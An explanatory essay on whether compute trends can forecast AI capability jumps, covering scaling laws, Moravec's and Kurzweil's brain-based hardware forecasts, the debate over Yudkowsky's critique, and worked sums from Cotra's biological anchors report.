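# Can Compute Trends Forecast Sudden Jumps in AI Capability?

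## What does it mean to forecast AI from computing power, and what counts as a jump?

Compute-based forecasting is a way to predict when very capable AI will arrive. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such an AI, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, and finds the first year they can afford enough. The best-known example is Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra derived the computation needed for training from estimates of the computation that brains and evolution perform.

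Most of these forecasts are about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Cotra describes this as economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Writers often use the term loosely alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but Cotra thinks a model could set off that kind of growth while being somewhat less capable than a person overall.

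The usual objection to forecasting AI from computing power is that AI advances through new ideas, which nobody can schedule, so the computing budget doesn't determine when the next big jump will come. The strength of this objection depends on what the forecaster is extrapolating and what the critic means by a jump.

### Training, FLOP and logarithmic axes

A developer can get a computer to do a task by writing out the instructions or by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network guesses at example after example while an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the guesses. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay summary of Cotra's report, gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using a million labelled photos, though nobody wrote a rule for doing so.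 Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic.

The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. For language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Running the network forwards takes two, and working backwards through it to find the right adjustments takes about four more. Training a model with a billion parameters on a hundred billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

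FLOP/s is a rate, related to FLOP as miles per hour is to miles. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would finish training the billion-parameter model in a week. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same machine would need nearly 16,000 years to do that much computation.

Numbers this far apart are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Each step up a logarithmic axis multiplies by ten, so anything that grows by a constant factor every year appears as a straight line. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold. On an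 ordinary axis, this steady growth would look flat in the early years and explosive in the last year or two. A logarithmic axis lets a forecaster compare the data with a straight line and see a real change in the trend as a kink.

Small uncertainty in the growth rate of compute becomes large over several years. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from four to six times a year. Over five years, the low end compounds to about a thousandfold increase and the high end to nearly an eight-thousandfold one.

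### What more compute buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error, its "loss", to its compute, size or data. The basic form is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found the loss falling along smooth curves of this type, across about eight orders of magnitude of compute, with no sign yet of the floor. The exponent α was small, about 0.05. Ten times the compute thus cut the loss by only about 11%, and doubling a model's parameters cut it by about 5%. The returns are poor but remarkably dependable. They are also only a fit: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, stresses that the slope differs from one experimental setting to another and that the law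 is a local description, with no theorem behind it.

There is decent evidence that extra compute has improved language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed over 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that growth in compute contributed more to the improvement than better algorithms did. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a measure closer to useful work, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Comparing models within a family is a sensible check because they share most of their design, but two families is a small sample.

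Forecasters cannot infer a model's abilities from its loss alone. For example, they cannot tell from an 11% drop in prediction error whether a model can now run a laboratory. They have to estimate the compute needed for TAI some other way, and this is the weakest part of the method.

### The crossing

AI systems improve each year because developers buy more computing power, or compute, and researchers find algorithms that need less of it. Ho and colleagues count one algorithm as twice as good as another if it reaches the same score with half the compute. Forecasters combine the two sources of progress into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a chosen base year.

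Call the effective compute available to the largest training run C(t), and call the amount that TAI needs R. The forecast date is when C(t) reaches R. If effective compute starts at C₀ and grows by a constant factor g each year, then after t years it stands at C₀ · gᵗ. Setting that equal to R and taking logarithms gives the wait:

T = log(R / C₀) / log(g)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, TAI requires 10³³, and effective compute grows eightfold a year. The gap is six orders of magnitude. Eightfold growth closes about 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, so closing the gap would take about 6.6 years.

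If R is ten times larger, the wait lengthens by 1.1 years. If growth is fourfold a year instead of eightfold, the wait stretches to ten years. The date is fairly insensitive to R and much more sensitive to g, because R sits inside a logarithm. Nobody knows R, and Cotra told Filan that her estimate of it spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Crossing that range would take 24 years at eightfold growth and 73 at twofold growth. Forecasters therefore spread their probability over many values of R and report a probability for each year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has the same structure, but its requirement does not come from biology.

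Two of the simplifications call for caution. The first is that C(t) is smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that gains from algorithms have been uneven, with long quiet stretches between rare changes of design. The second is that Cotra uses the crossing date, when the computation becomes affordable, as a proxy for the arrival of TAI. She grants that TAI could come sooner, if several specialised systems did the job together, or later, if developers lacked the right data or training environments. Epoch AI's guide to the report suggests treating the date as a "soft upper bound", because training one giant model is an unusually brute-force route. By contrast, the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn points out in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that the method only predicts when somebody could train such a model. He guesses that it would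 take zero to four more years for someone to build it and for it to affect the economy.

### Four things people call a jump

A discontinuity in level is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Explosives are the clearest example. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, reports that explosives went from roughly half as effective as TNT to twice as effective over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT.

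A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress, and it can happen without a sudden leap. For example, the record score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) came out. Older kinds of model gained 6 points a year. Slope changes and discontinuities often occur together. Grace found sharp changes of rate in 15 of 38 historical trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

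A threshold effect comes from the way people measure progress. Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 60 and successive models get 52, 56 and 60. Their marks rise steadily, but a chart of passes shows two failures and then a sudden success. Similarly, aeroplanes improved year by year from 1903, but none could compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown managed it in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Researchers disagree about how many of the "emergent abilities" of language models, skills that appear abruptly in larger models, are threshold effects.

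A paradigm shift is a change in the basic method of building AI, such as the move from hand-written search to trained neural networks. Discontinuities, changes of slope and threshold effects are patterns on a chart that such a shift can cause. A new method might raise performance at once, start out no better than the old one and then improve faster, or carry a steadily rising score past a threshold. It might also produce no visible change in the trend, if it only keeps the old trend going after the old method has stopped improving.

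Progress can be fast without a jump. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes continuity as a measure of "surprise" and treats it separately from speed. Fivefold growth every year is very fast, but it contains no jump as long as each new point continues the earlier trend.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts (2019) measures how many years of progress a jump is worth. The researcher divides the progress since the last data point by the past yearly rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed, so that a long period without progress followed by a catch-up doesn't count as a discontinuity. A result of ten years or more is "substantial", and a hundred or more is "large". The discontinuity is "robust" if the researcher also judges that the new point clearly breaks with an established trend.

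Take an invented machine with these record scores:

| Year | Score |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 10 |
| 2014 | 14 |
| 2018 | 18 |
| 2020 | 40 |

Up to 2018 the score rose by one point a year. The 2020 machine added 22 points, or 22 years of progress, in two years, so the discontinuity is 20 years. But the early scores also fit an exponential curve quite well (it would put 2014 at 13.4). On that curve the move from 18 to 40 is only about 11 years of progress, so the discontinuity shrinks to just under nine years and no longer qualifies as substantial. Real cases can be this sensitive to the choice of trend. The SS *Great Eastern*, an unusually large steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its trend on Grace's usual method, but 11 to 13 years ahead assuming ship sizes were already following an accelerating curve.

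The measure can also give a large AI advance a low score. On a trend that multiplies by five each year, ten years of progress is a factor of nearly ten million. A new method that did the work of a hundred times more compute would be a major advance, but it would score only 2.9 years. The same arithmetic applies to the crossing formula, where multiplying C by a factor k brings the date forward by log(k) / log(g) years. In the example with eightfold growth, an immediate hundredfold improvement would shorten the wait from 6.6 years to 4.4.

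### What a crossing date leaves open

The formula has terms for C and R but none for ability, so it cannot by itself show whether there will be a jump. Two very different worlds could both reach R in 2033. In one, AI takes over more work every year until, in 2033, the total passes the threshold that defines TAI. In the other, models stay mediocre until 2032 and then can suddenly do almost everything. The forecast is the same for both. To predict whether there will be a jump, a forecaster also needs a curve that links compute to ability. The time-horizon fit described above is such a curve, and because it is smooth, it predicts no jump.

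A forecaster can date a jump if it happens at a known amount of compute. Grace's account of the first intercontinental missiles, in 1957, shows how well forecasting from a known threshold can work. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must travel at about 7,000 knots or more, far faster than any plane of the time. Anyone watching rocket speeds climb faster than plane speeds could have predicted that a jump was coming, roughly when, and roughly how big it would be. That threshold followed from physics, and there is no comparable theory for AI yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI as "assumed rather than demonstrated".

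The size of a jump is harder to forecast than its date. The missile's speed followed from its range, but R does not determine how much ability would rise as compute passed it. The tenfold increase in economic growth in Cotra's account of TAI is part of how she defines TAI, not a forecast of the jump's size.

Forecasting from compute gives almost no information about what a jump would consist of. The method includes new algorithms only as a rate of improvement, so a forecaster can project ten more years of them without being able to name one. This is harmless as long as new ideas do what the old ones did and get a little more out of each FLOP. But Cotra's R is the compute that TAI would need with the algorithms and architectures of 2020. If a new idea made that the wrong starting point, the curve would not show it until after someone had come up with the idea.

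## How did the first forecasts from brain size work, and how did they turn out?

In the early 1970s, long before Cotra, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began using the brain to estimate how much computing power AI needs. He was trying to get a computer to see in stereo and found that his laboratory's machine was far too slow. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a short history of his own forecasts, Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the computers of the day were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec decided that the field needed better hardware, which had a trend he could plot.

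### Scaling up from the retina

Nobody knew how to measure what a whole brain computes, so Moravec started with a part that engineers could already imitate. The retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, picks out edges and movement in an image, and robot-vision programs do much the same. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the sum. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports on its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such report. Matching the retina therefore takes

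10⁶ reports × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

Moravec then multiplied the retina's figure by how much larger the brain is. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he multiplied by ten thousand and got 10¹³ operations a second. In *The Universal Robot* he equated this to ten thousand Cray 2s, leading supercomputers of the time. In the 1998 paper he used the ratio of the two volumes, about 100,000, and got 10¹⁴. He later explained that he had switched from counting neurons to measuring volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

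Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the least certain step in the estimate. Moravec's 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume can change the answer a hundredfold.

Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second), a thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS he estimated for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a third would have sounded plausible too if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power to win.

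### Turning the estimate into a date

Moravec argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He did not expect anyone to use the first powerful enough supercomputer as an artificial person, since real people were plentiful and much cheaper. He therefore based his forecast date on when a computer with enough power would be cheap, rather than when the first one would exist.

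The forecast date also depended on how fast computers kept improving. A robotics program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS to work with, so matching the brain would take 200,000 times as much computing power, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Computer performance had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. One doubling a year would close the gap around 2016, one every 18 months around 2024, and one every two years around 2033. Moravec settled on the 2020s.

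Moravec also drew a rough link between computing power and ability, which a forecast date alone doesn't provide. At 1 MIPS a vision program could track a white line, at 10 MIPS it could follow complex grey patches, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He used this link to explain why decades of faster computers had produced so little AI. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers, short of money and spread over more groups, kept using machines of about 1 MIPS. On his account, these machines had the computing power of an insect, and AI had performed at about that level.

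### Did Moravec predict strong AI for 2010?

The best-known criticism of this forecast is *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. It contains an imaginary conversation in which Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI, an older term for AGI, will arrive around 2010, when supercomputers reach 10¹³ operations a second.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's dialogue, several readers objected that Moravec had made no such forecast. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano traced the date to one sentence of *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote there that if computing kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for a humanlike machine "before 2010", and a $1,000 personal computer would have it "by 2030". Christiano took the book to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030,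 with broad error bars. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo found a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028, and a passage suggesting that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years. The essayist Gwern argued that, in Moravec's view, serious research could start only once the computing power was there, and would then take time.

Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have pushed his forecast back by 1998, after watching ten years go by. The later texts can't rule this out. In 1998 Moravec expected the last human skills to fall "within another half century", and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050. But his defenders have the stronger argument, because the 1988 sentence already included the $1,000 computer of 2030, and Moravec recalled that by the mid-1980s, before the book came out, he had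 stopped expecting anyone to build a supercomputer for AI.

### Kurzweil's brain and evolution's bill

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did a similar sum with a larger brain. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, counts connections between neurons instead of scaling up from a working part:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ a second

Kurzweil's estimate is 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 figure, and Kurzweil called it conservatively high. He expected supercomputers to reach that level by 2010 and $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023.

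Kurzweil's trend was steeper than an ordinary exponential. He had plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic axis and found that they curved upwards, so he fitted a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows. If V is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys, his formula is

log₁₀ V = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

On this curve, V grows about 1.8-fold a year in 2000 and 2.1-fold a year by 2023, when it reaches 10¹⁶. That growth rate turned out to be too high.

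Another early estimate measured the computation evolution used to produce the human brain. Yudkowsky describes an anonymous calculation from around 2006 that added up the operations performed by every brain that had lived before modern humans. The total was something like 10⁴³ (he says he has forgotten the exact figure), and its author concluded that AGI was nowhere near. This was an estimate of the total computation needed to find a mind by blind search, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the rate of computation needed to run one that already exists. Cotra later used a total of this kind as one of her anchors.

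Yudkowsky thought the estimate of 10⁴³ FLOP absurdly large, since engineers need not search as wastefully as natural selection did. It could also be too small. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom point out that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere. If Earth was very lucky, evolution here took less computation than such a search usually would. Training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about sixteen orders of magnitude less than 10⁴³.

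### Which hardware forecasts came true

Moravec's hardware dates held up well. By the early 2000s several supercomputers had passed 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec noted that Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2004 by wiring together 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. Yudkowsky, who dates the crossing to 2008, concedes that Moravec "just about nailed this part". There is less evidence for cheap machines. In a talk transcribed by Coconote, Kurzweil showed a chart that ends at about 65 billion calculations a second per dollar, or 6.5 × 10¹³ for $1,000.

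| Forecast | Power and price | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $10 million | before 2010 | met by 2004, for about $6 million |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $1,000 | by 2030 | met early, on Kurzweil's chart |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | before 2030 | about two thirds of the way on the same chart |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | around 2023 | about 300 times short |

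Moravec counted instructions and Kurzweil counted calculations, which are not quite the same, so the last three rows are accurate only to within a factor of several. That difference is too small to explain a 300-fold gap. At one doubling a year, a factor of 300 shifts a forecast by a little over eight years, and slower growth shifts it by more, although Kurzweil wrote that even an error of orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would shift his dates by relatively few years.

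*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) calls the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate" and speaks of Moravec's "vindication". But the vindication came late, since supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations a second and no strong AI followed in 2010.

One reason is that the calculation counted the computation needed to run a brain but not the computation needed to train one. A machine doing 10¹³ operations a second would need about 1.6 million years to do the computation that trained Grok 4. In 1998 Moravec imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would work through large training sets and copy the results into every robot, but he didn't include them when he calculated the date.

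Kurzweil called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design. His 2005 book gave a fuller version of the argument and predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human one) by 2029. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts finds a gap in that version. Kurzweil argued that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, but he never estimated in years how that growth compared with the growth of hardware, so he gave no reason to expect both to be ready at the same time. The software behind today's leading models instead came from training neural networks on huge collections of text and other data. Kurzweil had mentioned training neural networks on documents as a possible route, but he thought copying the brain was the most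 compelling.

Yudkowsky's main objection holds even if he misread Moravec's date. He argues that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind would take at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. He also argues that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is a poor guide to the amount a machine would need. In the dialogue, his imaginary Moravec answers that even an error of three orders of magnitude is only ten years of hardware progress, so the forecast becomes 2000 to 2020. That is a fair point about logarithms, but it assumes that the brain estimate is at least roughly the right quantity. The years around 2010 did not support that assumption, because the hardware trend held and nobody could have told how far away AGI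 was from the fact that hardware had reached the brain estimate.

### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky also criticized the habits of forecasters. He cited Platt's law, a joke he credits to Charles Platt, which says that every AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years, and Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050. Yudkowsky suspected that thirty years just sounds reasonable, and that a model with enough adjustable parts will produce that answer whatever the evidence.

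Kurzweil fits as well. By his own account in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent talks, he predicted in 1999 that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, 30 years later. Other forecasts fit less well. Moravec's 1988 dates were 22 and 42 years ahead. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, at most 35 years ahead. Yudkowsky himself, aged nineteen, predicted the decisive breakthrough for 2020, 21 years ahead.

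A proper test of the law needs more forecasts than those a critic happens to remember. In the comments under Yudkowsky's dialogue, Kokotajlo posted a graph of past predictions collected by AI Impacts, which plotted the year each forecast was made against the year it gave for AI's arrival. Matthew Barnett added a line showing where the points would fall if every forecaster had said "thirty years". He judged the law "pretty much empirically validated", at least by the standards he would expect of a half-joking law. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought the data from before 1994 were barely usable and saw a median of about 35 years in later forecasts.

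Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, disagreed. He thought a trendline fitted to the forecasts would not lie close to Barnett's line, and that by 2020 it would point to a wait of more than thirty years. He also noted that readers of Cotra's report had reached quite different dates. His own median was forty years away, while several people he knew had settled on fifteen years or less. The disagreement is partly about how close the forecasts must be to Barnett's line to count as a match. They cluster at a few decades, but a median of 35 years with a wide spread is weak evidence that forecasters habitually say thirty.

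Karnofsky also thought Moravec deserved more credit. Even if the forecast is read as 2010 to 2020, he found it impressive for a technology that nobody had a plan for building and that most people at the time assumed was nowhere close. The sooner TAI arrives, the closer Moravec will have been, so Yudkowsky, who expected it earlier than Karnofsky did, had more reason to be impressed. Christiano similarly argued that anyone who calls this a trick that never works should name a method that has done better. Yudkowsky's answer, in effect, is that nobody should expect to predict when such a technology will arrive until it is about two years away.

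Forecasters' habit of saying "thirty years" does not make every such forecast wrong. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, a thirty-year forecast made in 1988 will have been twelve years too early, one made in 2000 exactly right, and one made in 2020 twenty years too late.

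## How does the biological anchors method turn a brain estimate into a date?

Cotra told Filan that forecasts like Moravec's and Kurzweil's predicted dates that were too early because they underestimated the computation needed to find the right program for a computer as powerful as a brain. In her 2020 report, she mainly tries to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.

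### From a brain to a model

The first number comes from a separate report by Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, on how much computing power it takes to match the brain. He based his estimate on synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ of them. Each passes a signal about once a second, and handling a signal takes the equivalent of 1 to 10 FLOP. His central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, between Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶.

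Carlsmith examined many places where the brain might do far more computing than this estimate counts, as many people think it must, and found most of them implausible. One candidate is the inside of the neurons. But synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so the processing inside a neuron would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as a single synaptic signal before it dominated the total. Cotra still allows a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty around the figure.

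Cotra then assumes that a transformative model would need to run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times the brain's rate. Part of the reason is that human-made things tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. Cameras are bulkier than eyes and record less detail, and solar panels capture more of the sun's energy than leaves do but cost far more to make. Paul Christiano, whom she consulted, compared human-made machines with natural ones and estimated that the machines were one to three orders of magnitude worse on energy use. Cotra takes off about one order of magnitude because a transformative model wouldn't have to do everything a brain does, which leaves a factor of ten.

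The allowance also addresses the problem that brain estimates stay the same while algorithms improve. Someone who counted synapses in 1960 would have got the same 10¹⁵ and concluded that AI needed as much computation then as in 2020, even though the algorithms of 1960 were much worse. Comparing the machines of a given year with their natural counterparts ties the estimate to that year. Cotra admits that the comparison is too imprecise to distinguish 2010 from 2020, so she made her range wide enough that shifting it by ten years of algorithmic progress would change little.

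### The training formula

Cotra estimates the computation needed for training with the formula

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

- **F** is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much as a person would in one second. For a language model, a subjective second is about three or four words of reading. The median for F is 10¹⁶.
- **H** is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. It is the amount of thinking a model must do to produce one useful training example.
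- **P** is the number of parameters.
- **K** and **α** are the constants of a scaling law, and K·P^α is the number of training examples needed. Cotra uses about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α.

Cotra estimates P, the number of parameters, from F, the FLOP/s needed to run the model. Neural networks in 2020 used 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran, and a model working at human speed might run 0.1 to 10 times a second. That gives a range of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She uses about 30, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

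With α at 0.8, doubling the number of parameters raises the number of examples needed by about 74%. The value of 0.8 is a judgement. Theory suggests that the examples needed should grow in proportion to parameters, which would make α 1, while the language-model experiments by Kaplan and colleagues gave 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure.

Cotra tries the formula on a smaller problem, training a model to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does. People take hours to learn an unfamiliar game, so she sets H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She supposes that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The sum is

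10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, training a model that learns video games quickly would cost about $200 million. Cotra thought it unsurprising that nobody had done this, since such a model isn't worth that much.

### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length, H, is how long a model must work during training before it gets feedback on how well it did, whereas the time horizon describes a finished model. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback immediately. A StarCraft program might play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. A model working on hard mathematics might spend an hour on a problem before anyone checks the solution, and an animal may live for years before it reproduces or fails to. The total computation needed for training is proportional to H, so going from one second per example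 to one hour multiplies it by 3,600.

Cotra distinguishes long horizons from noisy feedback. A network learning to recognise cats will need more photos if it gets feedback on only one in ten of its guesses, but it can look at them all at once, and she was willing to assume that existing scaling laws cover that. A model learning to make coffee has a longer horizon, because it has to walk to the kitchen, put the pot on, wait for it to boil and pour, in that order, before anybody can judge the result. She did not trust past trends for long-horizon tasks because horizons were getting longer. She told Filan that the programs that played Atari games in 2015 looked about 7 seconds ahead, while those that played StarCraft and Dota, two complex strategy games, looked 5 to 10 minutes ahead.

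H is the biggest source of uncertainty in her report. She considers any value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and her ranges extend to a billion seconds, about 32 years.

Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how inefficiently neural networks learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of text. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while professional players train for a few years. Cotra thought that a single model could transform the economy only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as a person, and she doubted that researchers could write such a learning procedure by hand. They would have to train the model to be a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Evolution produced good learners over generations that lasted months or years, so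 it might take months or years of subjective time to tell which of two similar models learns better.

The horizon could turn out much shorter in several ways. Trainers can reward steps that they know pay off later. They can also break long jobs into short ones. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that learns only to write a good next sentence, then writes an essay one sentence at a time. A short-horizon skill may also be enough on its own. OpenAI's Dota program had a horizon of about 2 minutes in a game that lasts about 20, but it beat human players because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

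Real training would mix examples of many lengths, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one simple model, Cotra gives a fraction q of the training examples to one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, which changes the training compute by a factor of about 150,000. In 2020 nobody had measured anything that would determine q.

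She therefore splits the range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale. The short horizon runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium horizon runs from 1,000 to 1 million seconds, with a median of about 9 hours. The long horizon runs from 1 million to 1 billion seconds, with a median of about a year.

### The medium-horizon sum

Nine hours is about 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds. Putting the central values into the formula gives

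- examples needed: 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴
- training FLOP: 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵

Cotra's published median for the medium horizon is 3 × 10³⁴, about a seventh of this. Her program draws a value for each quantity from a probability distribution, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of answers, rather than multiplying central values together. The median of the products doesn't generally equal the product of the medians. One of the uncertain quantities, α, is also an exponent, so a small change in it has a large effect. Lowering α from 0.80 to 0.74 would divide the answer by about seven and close the gap. The gap is less than one order of magnitude, while the inputs are uncertain by several.

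### The six anchors

The three horizons give three of the six anchors. The other three, the genome, lifetime and evolution anchors, each use a different quantity from biology. Every median in the table is the computation training would require with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁷, later moved to 10²⁸ | 5% |
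| Short-horizon network | Brain-scale network, seconds to minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-scale network, hours to days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Brain-scale network, months to years per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
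| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime sum is the simplest. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

That was only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar. Cotra then multiplies it by 1,000, a figure she calls somewhat arbitrary, to get the median of 10²⁷. She raises the estimate partly because existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and because babies may be born with a head start, such as a rough idea of what faces look like. Christiano's comparison also suggested that human products cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as natural ones. That gap is bigger than the one for running them, and Cotra thought training a model was more like manufacturing.

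The evolution sum needs the time since the first neurons and the computation that animals were doing at a typical moment. Neurons go back about 600 million years, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. She takes the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does about 10⁴ FLOP/s, and supposes that 10²¹ of these were alive at any time:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

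10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Humans barely affect the result. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each total 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, less than the total for worms, and humans did not exist for most of evolutionary history. Cotra could think of ways for researchers to improve on natural selection, such as using smaller populations, but she did not adjust the estimate because she thought she might have undercounted elsewhere. For the simplest animals, simulating the DNA could take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

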